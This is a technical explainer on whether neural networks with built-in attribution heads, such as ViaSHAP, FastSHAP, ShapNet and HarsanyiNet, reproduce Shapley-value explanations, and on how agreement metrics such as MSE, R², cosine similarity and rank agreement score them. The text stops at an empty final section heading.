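# Attribution heads and Shapley values: whether a model's built-in explanations match post-hoc ones, and how fidelity is measured

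## What should the numbers from an attribution head equal?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. If a model scores loan applications using income, existing debt and years in the current job, the attribution for one applicant is three numbers, positive where a feature raised the score and negative where it lowered it. Such numbers are useful to lenders in the United States, who must by law give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers have proposed explanation methods for drawing up these notices, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

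A linear model multiplies each feature's value by a coefficient and adds the results, so the simplest attribution for a feature is that product. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that the product measures the feature against an alternative value of zero, so it depends on how the feature is coded. In the paper's example, which uses the same model and the same man, gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, though the prediction is the same.

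Neural networks have no coefficients to read off like this, so most explanations of them are post hoc. After training, a separate procedure runs the model on many altered copies of the input and calculates scores from the outputs. This takes extra computation for every prediction.

Alternatively, the model can output the scores itself through an attribution head, the part of a model that produces one score per input feature. The scores are summed to form the prediction. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, ViaSHAP. For each class, its network outputs one number per feature and adds them up. A standard function such as the sigmoid can then turn the total into a probability. A variant adds a constant to the sum.

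With such a head, the scores always add up to the model's output before that last conversion. But the network can use the whole input to compute each score, so the score for income can also depend on debt. The network could even put the entire total in one score and set the others to zero without changing the prediction. Deciding what each score should equal therefore requires another criterion, usually the Shapley value, which *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes as the de facto standard for feature attribution.

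### Coalitions and the Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a game-theoretic rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's marginal contribution is the profit with that person minus the profit without them, and it depends on who else is there. Shapley's rule averages this contribution over every order in which the staff could arrive.

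For a model, the features take the place of the employees. A coalition is a subset of the features that count as present while the rest count as absent. A value function, written v, gives the model's output for each coalition. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the full set of features and S runs over the coalitions that leave i out. The bracket holds the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

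Four properties single this rule out:

- The scores add up to the output with all features present minus the output with none (efficiency).
- Two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score (symmetry).
- A feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero (the null player or dummy property).
- If one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two (linearity).

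Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the theorem and the definitions behind it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) reached the same formula from a slightly different set of properties and named the resulting scores SHAP values.

The theorem starts from a value function, and a model does not come with one. A trained network expects a number in every input, so somebody has to decide what it receives when a feature is absent. Three choices dominate:

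- Baseline replacement sets each absent feature to a fixed value, such as zero or the feature's mean.
- Marginal expectation fills the absent features with values from other rows of the data, ignoring the features that are present, and averages the outputs.
- Conditional expectation averages the output over values of the absent features that are likely given the features that are present.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight formulations in all. Each yields its own Shapley values for the same model and input, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this variety makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless. That is too harsh if the theorem is read as a statement about the value function v. But "the Shapley values of this model" is an incomplete description until the value function is named.

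### A model with three features

Suppose the model is f = 2a + b + 3bc, the input has a, b and c all equal to 1, and absent features are replaced with a baseline of 0. With no features present, the output is 0. The feature a alone gives 2, b alone gives 1 and c alone gives 0. Together, a and b give 3, a and c give 2, and b and c give 4, because the term 3bc adds 3 only when b and c are both present. All three features give 6, which is the prediction to explain.

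Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The four properties give the same result without any averaging. By linearity, we can treat the terms 2a, b and 3bc as three separate games. In the first, only a matters, so it takes the whole 2. In the second, b takes the whole 1. In the third, a is irrelevant and b and c are interchangeable, so b and c split the 3 evenly. Adding these shares gives 2 for a, 2.5 for b and 1.5 for c. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the general uniqueness proof, which works the same way. Any value function breaks down into simple games whose value is nonzero only when every feature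 in a given set is present, and the properties allow only one way to share out each game's value.

Suppose an attribution head outputs 2, 4 and 0 for this input. The prediction of 6 is correct and the scores sum to it, so the output shows no sign of error. But the scores are not the Shapley values, because they assign b all the credit for a term that depends equally on b and c. Every row of the table above also sums to 6, as do 6, 0 and 0, or 100, −94 and 0. Requiring the scores to sum to the prediction gives one equation with three unknowns, so infinitely many ways of dividing the credit satisfy it.

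Checking the sum therefore reveals little about whether scores are Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey call the sum the closest thing the field has to a universal target, and list several well-known post-hoc methods that meet it in other ways. For example, Integrated Gradients accumulates the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network layer by layer. Alkhatib and colleagues similarly note that the scores from networks with built-in explanations need not be Shapley values. ViaSHAP brings its scores close to Shapley values by adding a penalty, the Shapley loss, during training.

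If the baseline for c were 1 instead of 0, removing c would change nothing, and 2, 4 and 0 would be the model's exact Shapley values. Whether a head's attributions are correct can therefore depend on the choice of baseline, which its output does not show.

### KernelSHAP and the cost of exact values

Checking an attribution head requires reference Shapley values from a separate, trustworthy calculation. The formula uses the model's output for every coalition of features. With d features there are 2 to the power d coalitions, which is 8 for three features, 1,024 for ten, about a million for twenty and over a billion for thirty. Sarpong and Commey consider exact evaluation generally infeasible above 20 features. The calculation takes even longer when each output is itself an average. With marginal expectation over 100 rows of data, explaining one prediction from twenty features takes some 100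 million runs of the model. Chen and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Decision trees are an exception, because an algorithm can use the tree's structure to compute exact values quickly.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same 2017 paper, works for any model because it needs only the model's outputs. It treats the problem as a regression. The aim is to find scores that, when added up over the features of a coalition, come as close as possible to the model's output for that coalition:

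$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

subject to the condition that all the scores together equal v(N) − v(∅). The fraction is the Shapley kernel, a weight that favours very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one or of nine has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has about 0.0014. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the best-fitting scores are exactly the Shapley values.

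In the three-feature example the kernel gives all six intermediate coalitions the same weight, so one can check the fit by hand:

| Features present | Model output | Sum of Shapley values (2, 2.5, 1.5) | Sum of the head's scores (2, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| c | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| a, b | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| a, c | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| b, c | 4 | 4 | 4 |
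| a, b, c | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The Shapley values miss four of the outputs by 1.5 each, for a total squared error of 9. The head's scores match more outputs exactly, but they miss two by 3 each, for a total of 18. No set of three scores brings the error to zero, because addition cannot reproduce the product of b and c. The Shapley values are the best additive fit under this measure of error. With absolute instead of squared errors, both columns would total 6.

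KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel and solves the regression on that sample, because a regression over all coalitions would save no work. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, showed that the resulting estimate converges to the true values as the sample grows. They could not establish whether it is also unbiased, meaning right on average at any sample size, so they derived a second version that provably is. They ran both versions 250 times on a prediction from a census income dataset. Nearly all the error in both came from random variation between runs, and the original version varied less. Drawing each coalition together with its complement reduced the variation further.

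When an attribution head's scores are compared with estimated Shapley values, some of the gap may be noise in the estimates. Alkhatib and colleagues found that ViaSHAP's scores differed markedly from KernelSHAP's estimates at first, but the two came closer as KernelSHAP used more coalitions. For their reference values, they ran the unbiased version of KernelSHAP until it converged.

### Agreement, faithfulness and "fidelity"

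Agreement is how close a head's scores come to the reference values. In the example, the head that outputs 2, 4 and 0 matches the reference value for a and is off by 1.5 for both b and c.

Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what drives the model's output. Researchers usually test it by changing the input, such as by removing features in order of their scores and recording how fast the prediction drops. This test needs no reference values, and its result can differ from that of a comparison with the true Shapley values. Here, the true Shapley values and the head's scores both rank b first, a second and c last. Removing the features in that order takes the output from 6 to 2 and then to 0, so both explanations get the same score.

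Faithfulness can also be measured in more than one way. Shanklin and colleagues take three published criteria and show that any two of them can give opposite rankings of the same two explanations. They trace such conflicts to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, such as which changes to the input should count.

"Fidelity" can mean either closeness to a reference explanation or how well an explanation identifies the features that affect the model's prediction, so a fidelity score is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use it for how closely fast estimates of Shapley values match KernelSHAP references, and they keep "faithfulness" for tests that remove or restore features. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) also measures closeness to a reference, using datasets built so that the correct explanations are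 known. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of attributions for financial text, instead defines fidelity as the change in the prediction after the most or least important features are removed, and Shanklin and colleagues likewise list the word as a synonym for faithfulness. The benchmark *OpenXAI* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for both ideas, with "ground-truth faithfulness" for similarity to a reference explanation and "predictive faithfulness" for cases where no reference exists.

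## How does a network learn to output its own Shapley values?

KernelSHAP uses regression to fit its scores to the outputs of a trained model. ViaSHAP, which Alkhatib and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, does this regression during training. A single network makes the predictions, outputs the scores and computes the coalition outputs (its predictions from subsets of the features) that the scores have to fit.

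### A training step in ViaSHAP

For a training example x with the correct answer y, one step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the complete input. It outputs one score per feature, and the sum of the scores is the prediction.
2. Calculate the prediction loss, which measures how far the prediction is from y.
3. Draw a random coalition S and replace the features outside it with their baseline values.
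4. Run the same network on this masked input and on the baseline itself, where every feature is absent. Subtract the second output from the first.
5. Compare the result with the scores from step 1, summed over the features in S only. The squared gap is the Shapley loss for this coalition.
6. Add β times the Shapley loss to the prediction loss, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce the total.

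Write φ for the scores, V(x) for their sum, x with superscript S for the masked input and 0 for the baseline. For a model with one output, the Shapley loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shapley}}=\sum_x \mathbb{E}_{S\sim p}\Bigl[\Bigl(V(x^S)-V(0)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

and the network minimises the prediction loss plus β times this quantity. A classifier with several classes has one such term per class. The probability p of drawing a coalition is proportional to the Shapley kernel, the weight that the coalition has in KernelSHAP's regression. With ten features, about 20% of draws contain a single feature, another 20% contain nine, and only 7% contain five.

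The head from the earlier example outputs scores of 2, 4 and 0 when a, b and c all equal 1. If a training step draws the coalition {b}, the output is 1 for the masked input and 0 for the baseline, but the score for b is 4, so the gap is 3 and the penalty is 9. If it draws {b, c}, the output and the summed scores are both 4, so there is no penalty. With three features, all six partial coalitions are equally likely, so the average loss is the total squared error found earlier divided by six. That is 18/6 = 3 for these scores and 9/6 = 1.5 for the exact Shapley values. Moving credit from b to c to match the Shapley values therefore halves the average penalty and leaves the prediction at 6. Training never needs a known Shapley value as a target.

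By default, Alkhatib and colleagues set β to 10 and draw 32 coalitions per example for tabular data. They also tried from 1 to 128 coalitions and found that one was enough to train the model effectively. Sampling coalitions slows training. On the Adult dataset of census records, a pass over 1,000 examples took 0.029 seconds with 32 coalitions and 0.007 seconds with none. Once the model is trained, the explanations require no computation beyond the prediction. ViaSHAP needed 0.0026 seconds for 1,000 Adult records, while KernelSHAP needed 57 seconds. On Indian Pines, a dataset with 220 features, KernelSHAP took almost 12 hours for 1,000 predictions and ViaSHAP took 0.0023 seconds.

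The method depends more on baseline replacement than its formula suggests. When the team trained it with marginal expectation instead, averaging over 128 rows of data, predictions got worse on 13 of 14 datasets and the scores did not match the corresponding reference values. The paper does not identify the cause.

### FastSHAP and the separate explainer

ViaSHAP's Shapley loss has the same form as the loss *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses to train a separate explainer. The model to be explained is already trained, and the explainer is a second network that takes the same input and outputs the scores. Training changes only the explainer, so the coalition outputs stay the same and the explainer has a fixed target.

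The explainer's raw scores may not add up to the model's output, so FastSHAP corrects them by spreading the difference between the required total and the actual total equally over the features. Suppose an explainer outputs 2, 3 and 2.5 in the three-feature example. These add up to 7.5 and the total should be 6, so FastSHAP subtracts 0.5 from each and gets 1.5, 2.5 and 2. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never increases the Euclidean distance between the scores and the true Shapley values. On census data, applying it during training as well as afterwards cut the average error from 0.050 to 0.023.

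A finished model may also behave erratically on masked inputs if it never saw any in training. By default, FastSHAP addresses this by training a surrogate, a second network that learns to reproduce the original model's predictions from partly masked inputs. The ideal surrogate outputs the conditional expectation. The explainer then learns the surrogate's Shapley values, so any error in the surrogate carries over into the explanation. The surrogate is optional, and on a bank-marketing dataset FastSHAP also worked with marginal expectation and baseline replacement. In those tests, the sampling methods needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 model runs per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy.

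With unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a flexible enough explainer, FastSHAP would output exact Shapley values. In practice it approximates them, and it requires a second training run. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, training took 694 minutes, after which FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain the same 1,000 images, so FastSHAP takes less time overall, including training, for more than about 1,500 images. The explainer is a separate model, so it doesn't affect the original model's predictions.

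### Exact values by design

Some networks have a structure that makes their Shapley values easy to calculate exactly. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) builds such a network, called a ShapNet, from small modules that each take only a few features as input, usually two to four. A module with k features has only 2^k coalitions, so it can run its own small network on all of them and apply the Shapley formula directly.

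The shallow version of a ShapNet adds up the results of many modules. By linearity, the sums are the exact Shapley values of the whole model. In the three-feature example, one module could handle a and another b and c. The second module would evaluate its four coalitions, get 0, 1, 0 and 4, and assign 2.5 to b and 1.5 to c. But no module can represent an interaction among more features than it takes as input, and the computation grows quickly as modules get larger.

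A deep ShapNet stacks the modules in layers and feeds each layer's scores into the next. This lets distant features interact, but the exactness proof no longer applies. Wang and colleagues prove only that the final scores add up to the output and that absent features get zero. The scores from the head that outputs 2, 4 and 0 also add up to the output, so this guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee of exact Shapley values.

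Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, avoid the limit on the size of interactions. They use a decomposition named after the economist John Harsanyi, in which the interaction of a set S is what its members add together beyond the interactions of all smaller sets within it:

$$I(S)=v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{L\subsetneq S}I(L),\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

The second equation gives the Shapley value by dividing every interaction equally among the features in it. In the example, the interaction between b and c is 3, so each receives 1.5 from it.

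In an ordinary network, finding all the interactions requires a run for every coalition. In HarsanyiNet, each hidden unit represents one interaction. It takes input from a selected set of features or earlier units and outputs zero unless all of them are active. Masking any feature the unit depends on switches it off, and masking any other feature leaves it unchanged. The model's output is a weighted sum of the units, so a single run yields every interaction. Dividing each unit's contribution equally among the features it depends on gives the Shapley values.

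This design can represent at most as many interactions as the network has units. Chen and colleagues argue that this is enough, because they found only a few strong interactions when they examined ordinary trained networks. The guarantee holds only when absent features are replaced with a baseline built into the network. On images, the features are positions in a feature map that ordinary convolutional layers compute, so the exact Shapley values are for those positions, not for pixels.

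The HarsanyiNet paper compares the three designs by classification accuracy, in per cent:

| Dataset | HarsanyiNet | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2 | 40.2 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 89.3 | 20.5 | 73.5 |
| Census | 84.6 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| Yeast | 59.9 | 57.2 | 59.7 |
| TV news | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.5 |

The errors in the Shapley values were below one millionth for HarsanyiNet and the shallow ShapNet, which is rounding error, but ranged from 0.13 to 0.89 for the deep ShapNet. On the image datasets, the team checked exactness on only 12 randomly chosen positions per image, because a full check would have needed too many coalitions. Small modules reduced accuracy only slightly on tables with 8 to 12 features, but they made the shallow ShapNet nearly useless on images. The comparison doesn't include an unrestricted network, so it can't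 show how much accuracy HarsanyiNet loses to its own restrictions.

*A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to networks that process graphs, but uses the Aumann–Shapley value, a path-based relative of the Shapley value. Integrated Gradients approximates the Aumann–Shapley value.

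### Does ViaSHAP's optimum give exact Shapley values?

ViaSHAP places no such restrictions on the network, so whether it outputs Shapley values depends on the training loss. Alkhatib and colleagues state a theorem that a network at the global optimum of this loss computes the exact Shapley values of its own predictions. They try to prove it by showing that the scores at the optimum have three properties that together uniquely determine the Shapley value: the scores add up to the prediction, a feature without influence gets a score of zero, and a feature whose marginal contributions are at least as large in one model as in another gets at least as large a score in the first model.

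The first property holds by construction. The proof of the second relies on the claim that the Shapley loss has a minimum of zero because it cannot be negative, but a sum of squares can have a minimum above zero. The proof of the third also relies on the scores reproducing the output for every coalition, which would make the loss zero. The loss can be zero only if each feature adds the same amount to the output whichever other features are present, so no features can interact. In the example, b and c interact, so even the Shapley values leave a total squared error of 9.

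The theorem can still be literally true, because training can change the network's predictions. A network that outputs zero for every input has a Shapley loss of zero. So does any network in which each score depends only on its own feature and is zero at the baseline. The scores of such networks are exact Shapley values, but these networks have no interactions between features, so a special loss isn't needed to find those values. ViaSHAP minimises the Shapley loss together with the prediction loss. If accurate prediction requires interactions, the network that best balances the two losses will generally have a Shapley loss above zero, and the published proof does not cover that case.

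A sounder argument starts from a fixed value function. Among all scores that sum to the correct total, the Shapley values uniquely minimize the weighted squared error, even if the minimum error is above zero. KernelSHAP is based on this result, and Jethani and colleagues use it to prove that FastSHAP's optimum is exact.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, extend the argument to scores that are close to the optimum. They trained a FastSHAP-style explainer for image models and proved that its loss limits its average distance from the true Shapley values. For a single input, their calculation leads to an exact equation:

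$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathcal{L}^*+\frac{\lVert\phi-\phi^*\rVert^2}{2H_{d-1}},\qquad H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$$

Here φ\* is the vector of true Shapley values, L\* is their loss, and φ is any set of scores with the same total. The equation is exact because the loss rises equally steeply in every direction that keeps the total fixed. In the example, H and L\* are both 1.5. The scores 2, 4 and 0 differ from the Shapley values by 1.5 each for b and c, so the squared distance is 4.5. The equation gives 1.5 + 4.5/3 = 3, the same loss as before.

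The equation separates two reasons for a high Shapley loss. The first term comes from interactions in the model, which no additive scores can reproduce, and the second from errors in the scores. The loss alone does not show how large each term is. Covert and colleagues note that L\* is unknown in advance, which is one reason they consider their bound unappealing as a measure of accuracy. But they recommend the loss for choosing between explainers of the same model, where L\* is the same for all.

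This result also repairs ViaSHAP's theorem. Suppose a network has reached the lowest possible combined loss, but its scores for some training inputs are not the Shapley values of its own outputs. Replacing those scores with the Shapley values would not change their sum, so every prediction would stay the same on both complete and masked inputs. The prediction loss would not change and the Shapley loss would fall, so the combined loss could not have been the lowest possible. At a global optimum, the scores must therefore be exact Shapley values for the training inputs, with or without interactions. The argument assumes that the network can represent the replacement scores. It also assumes that training finds a global optimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

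ViaSHAP's scores can also equal the Shapley values only if V(0), the output at the baseline, is zero. This is because the scores add up to V(x), while Shapley values add up to V(x) minus V(0). If V(0) is not zero, the scores with the lowest loss are the Shapley values plus an equal share of V(0) for each feature. If the example model had a baseline output of 0.6, every score would be 0.2 too high.

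Alkhatib and colleagues recognise that an output of zero at the baseline may be a poor prediction, especially in regression or when one class is much more common than the others. Their variant adds a constant, learned in training, so that the baseline output need not be zero. Across 25 datasets, the constant made no significant difference to predictions or to agreement with the reference values.

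### The error bound for irrelevant features

The appendix to the ViaSHAP paper also covers a Shapley loss that is small but not zero. According to its argument, if the loss is ε², the gap for any coalition is at most ε, so a feature with no influence gets a score of at most 2ε in size.

The first step is wrong, because the loss is a weighted average over coalitions and a single squared gap can be larger than the average. For the scores 2, 4 and 0 the loss is 3, so by this step no gap should exceed √3, or about 1.73, but the gap for {b} is 3. The problem grows with the number of features. With ten, any particular coalition of five comes up about once in 3,600 draws, so its gap could be as much as 60 times the square root of the loss. The last line of the proof also uses the loss where it should use its square root. At a loss of 0.01, that line bounds the score at 0.02, while the argument itself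 would give 0.2.

The equation in the previous section provides a valid bound. An irrelevant feature has a Shapley value of zero, so its score cannot be further from zero than the whole set of scores is from the Shapley values:

$$|\phi_i|\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}$$

This again requires scores with the correct total. With ten features, the limit is about 2.4 times the square root of the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, L\*. The appendix is therefore right that scores for irrelevant features shrink towards zero as training approaches the optimum, although not for the reason it gives. But because L\* is unknown, the training loss does not show how close to zero a particular score must be.

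### Training can change the model as well as the scores

FastSHAP explains a fixed model, so L\* is also fixed and training can reduce the loss only by improving the scores. In ViaSHAP, the same parameters determine the scores and the value function, so training can also reduce the loss by weakening the interactions between features, which makes L\* smaller.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. Let the example model be 2a + b + kbc, where k can change and the other terms cannot. For the input with all features equal to 1, the exact Shapley values have a Shapley loss of k²/6. If the correct answer is 6 and the prediction loss is the squared error, the combined loss is

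$$(3-k)^2+\beta\,\frac{k^2}{6}$$

Without the Shapley loss, the best k is 3 and the prediction is correct. With β at ViaSHAP's default of 10, the best k is 1.125 and the model predicts 4.125. Its scores of 2, 1.5625 and 0.5625 are the exact Shapley values of its own output, so they would match reference values perfectly. A real network has many other parameters that could make up for part of the lost accuracy, so the effect could be much smaller there.

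Whether this happens in trained ViaSHAP models is an open question, since Alkhatib and colleagues do not report the strength of interactions. It also depends on whether the gradient passes through the outputs for masked inputs. Their published algorithm takes the gradient of the entire loss, including those outputs. Elsewhere, they describe the predictor as a black box supplied at each training step, which could mean that the gradient treats them as constants. Training would then put less direct pressure on interactions, though every update would still change the value function.

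ViaSHAP's accuracy results offer some indirect evidence that the Shapley loss does not remove interactions essential to these tasks. Removing them should have lowered AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. ViaSHAP had a higher AUC than an identical network trained without the Shapley loss on 15 of 25 datasets, a lower AUC on 6 and the same AUC on 4. Changing β also had little effect on AUC until β exceeded about 200, when the model no longer learned properly.

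That makes severe damage unlikely at the default setting, but it does not show that the interactions are intact. Weaker interactions could even improve predictions on small or noisy datasets by reducing overfitting. AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would not change if all outputs shrank uniformly, which would also lower the Shapley loss. A direct test would train the same network with and without the Shapley loss and compare the Harsanyi interactions of the two models. Until someone does this, close agreement between ViaSHAP's scores and its Shapley values is evidence only about the network trained with the Shapley loss, not about the same network trained for prediction alone.

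## How is agreement between two sets of attributions scored?

An attribution head and its reference values each provide one list of numbers per prediction, and a comparison usually reduces these lists to a single score. In the three-feature example, the head outputs 2, 4 and 0, and the reference values are 2, 2.5 and 1.5. Several common measures give this match a perfect score, while another gives it minus 8, because each measure ignores different kinds of error.

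### Measures that compare the values

Write φ for the head's scores, φ\* for the reference values and d for the number of features. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared gap:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac1d\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi_i^*)^2$$

The gaps in the example are 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so the MSE is 1.5. Any kind of error raises the MSE, but the MSE also depends on the unit of the model's output. If a model predicts house prices, switching from dollars to thousands of dollars divides the MSE by a million. MSEs from different datasets are therefore not comparable.

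The normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE) removes the unit by dividing the length of the error vector by the length of the reference vector:

$$\text{NRMSE}=\frac{\lVert\phi-\phi^*\rVert}{\lVert\phi^*\rVert}$$

The NRMSE here is 0.6. A head that outputs only zeros has an NRMSE of exactly 1, so a head with an NRMSE above 1 is worse than no explanation.

R-squared (R²) compares the head's error with the error of a very simple alternative, which gives every feature the average of the reference values:

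$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi_i^*)^2}{\sum_i(\phi_i^*-\bar\phi^*)^2}$$

For a single prediction, R² compares the head's squared error with the error from dividing the total equally among the features. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than an equal split, and there is no lower limit. In the example, the equal split 2, 2, 2 has a total squared error of 0.5 and the head has 4.5, so the head's R² is 1 − 4.5/0.5 = −8. It is this low partly because the reference values are close together. If the reference values were 2, 10 and −6 and the head missed them by the same amounts, its R² would be 0.96.

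### Cosine similarity and correlation

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists when they are treated as vectors:

$$\cos(\phi,\phi^*)=\frac{\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^*}{\lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert\phi^*\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so doubling every score doesn't change it. The head's cosine similarity is about 0.89, but the equal split, which gives every feature the same score, reaches 0.98. High cosine similarity is easy to achieve when the reference values all have the same sign and similar sizes.

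Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's own mean:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)(\phi_i^*-\bar\phi^*)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i^*-\bar\phi^*)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation ignores both scale and any constant added to all the scores. In the example, subtracting the means leaves 0, 2, −2 for the head and 0, 0.5, −0.5 for the reference. The differences between features are four times as large for the head as for the reference, but the correlation is exactly 1.

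Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, it equals

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i\delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where δ is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It ignores everything except the order, and in the example it is also 1.

A non-zero output at the baseline can shift every score from an attribution head by the same amount. Such a shift can sharply lower the cosine similarity and R² without affecting either correlation. When Alkhatib and colleagues trained ViaSHAP with marginal expectation on the Abalone dataset, the average Spearman correlation was 0.70, but the cosine similarity was 0.10 and R² was −14.28, a pattern that a constant shift could produce.

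Spearman correlation also depends on whether the scores are ranked by signed value or by magnitude. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, rank by magnitude and show how far Pearson and Spearman correlations can diverge. In one example, two explanations have a Pearson correlation of 1 but very different ranks. In another, the magnitudes are identical, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is −0.83 because the signs differ.

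For this reason, they used both correlations when they trained networks to make two post-hoc methods agree. The training also increased agreement between methods it did not target. On housing data, LIME and SmoothGrad put 79% of feature pairs in the same order, up from 56%. Only the network had changed, with a small loss of accuracy, so higher agreement can come from a model that is easier to explain.

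### Top features, ranks and signs

Users often look only at the most important features. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about when they consider two explanations to disagree. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, 19 different signs, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order among particular features of interest. The team turned these answers into six measures of agreement.

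Four of them use the k features with the largest magnitudes. Let T be the set of features that are in the top k of both explanations, and let r be a feature's rank. Then

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T|}{k},\qquad \text{rank agreement}=\frac{|\{i\in T:\,r_i=r_i^*\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{sign agreement}=\frac{|\{i\in T:\,\operatorname{sign}\phi_i=\operatorname{sign}\phi_i^*\}|}{k}$$

Feature agreement is the same as top-k overlap and ignores order, sign and size. Rank agreement ignores sign and size, and sign agreement ignores order and size. Signed rank agreement is the number of features in T that match in both rank and sign, divided by k, so it ignores size. All four ignore features outside the top k.

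The other two measures apply to any set F of features that the user chooses. Rank correlation is the Spearman correlation within F. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order:

$$\text{pairwise rank agreement}=\frac{\text{number of pairs in the same order}}{|F|(|F|-1)/2}$$

None of the six metrics compares the actual values. Krishna and colleagues designed them to compare different post-hoc methods, and for that purpose the omission makes sense. LIME outputs the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP outputs shares of the prediction, and 24 of the 25 interviewees said such values are not directly comparable. But a head trained to output Shapley values should match its reference in both unit and total, so the values are comparable and ignoring them discards useful information.

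### How one head can look perfect and useless

The table shows scores for the head from the example and for a second head that outputs 2.3, 2.2 and 1.5. Both heads' outputs sum to the correct total of 6.

| Measure | Head with 2, 4, 0 | Head with 2.3, 2.2, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| NRMSE | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| R² | −8 | 0.64 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.80 |
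| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Feature agreement, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement, k = 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement, k = 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement, k = 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1 | 0.67 |

Which head is better depends on how someone will use the scores. The first head ranks every feature correctly, which is enough for a lender who only needs to list the main reasons for a decision. But its scores can't be used to judge how much c matters, because it gives c a score of zero when c's Shapley value is a quarter of the prediction. The second head swaps the top two features, but each of its scores is within 0.3 of the reference.

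Attributions from trained models can also have a high rank correlation and a low R². *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) tested ShapPFN, a pretrained network with an attribution head. On one dataset, attributions from a version trained without the Shapley loss had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with KernelSHAP's but an R² of −0.46.

### Choices that change the score

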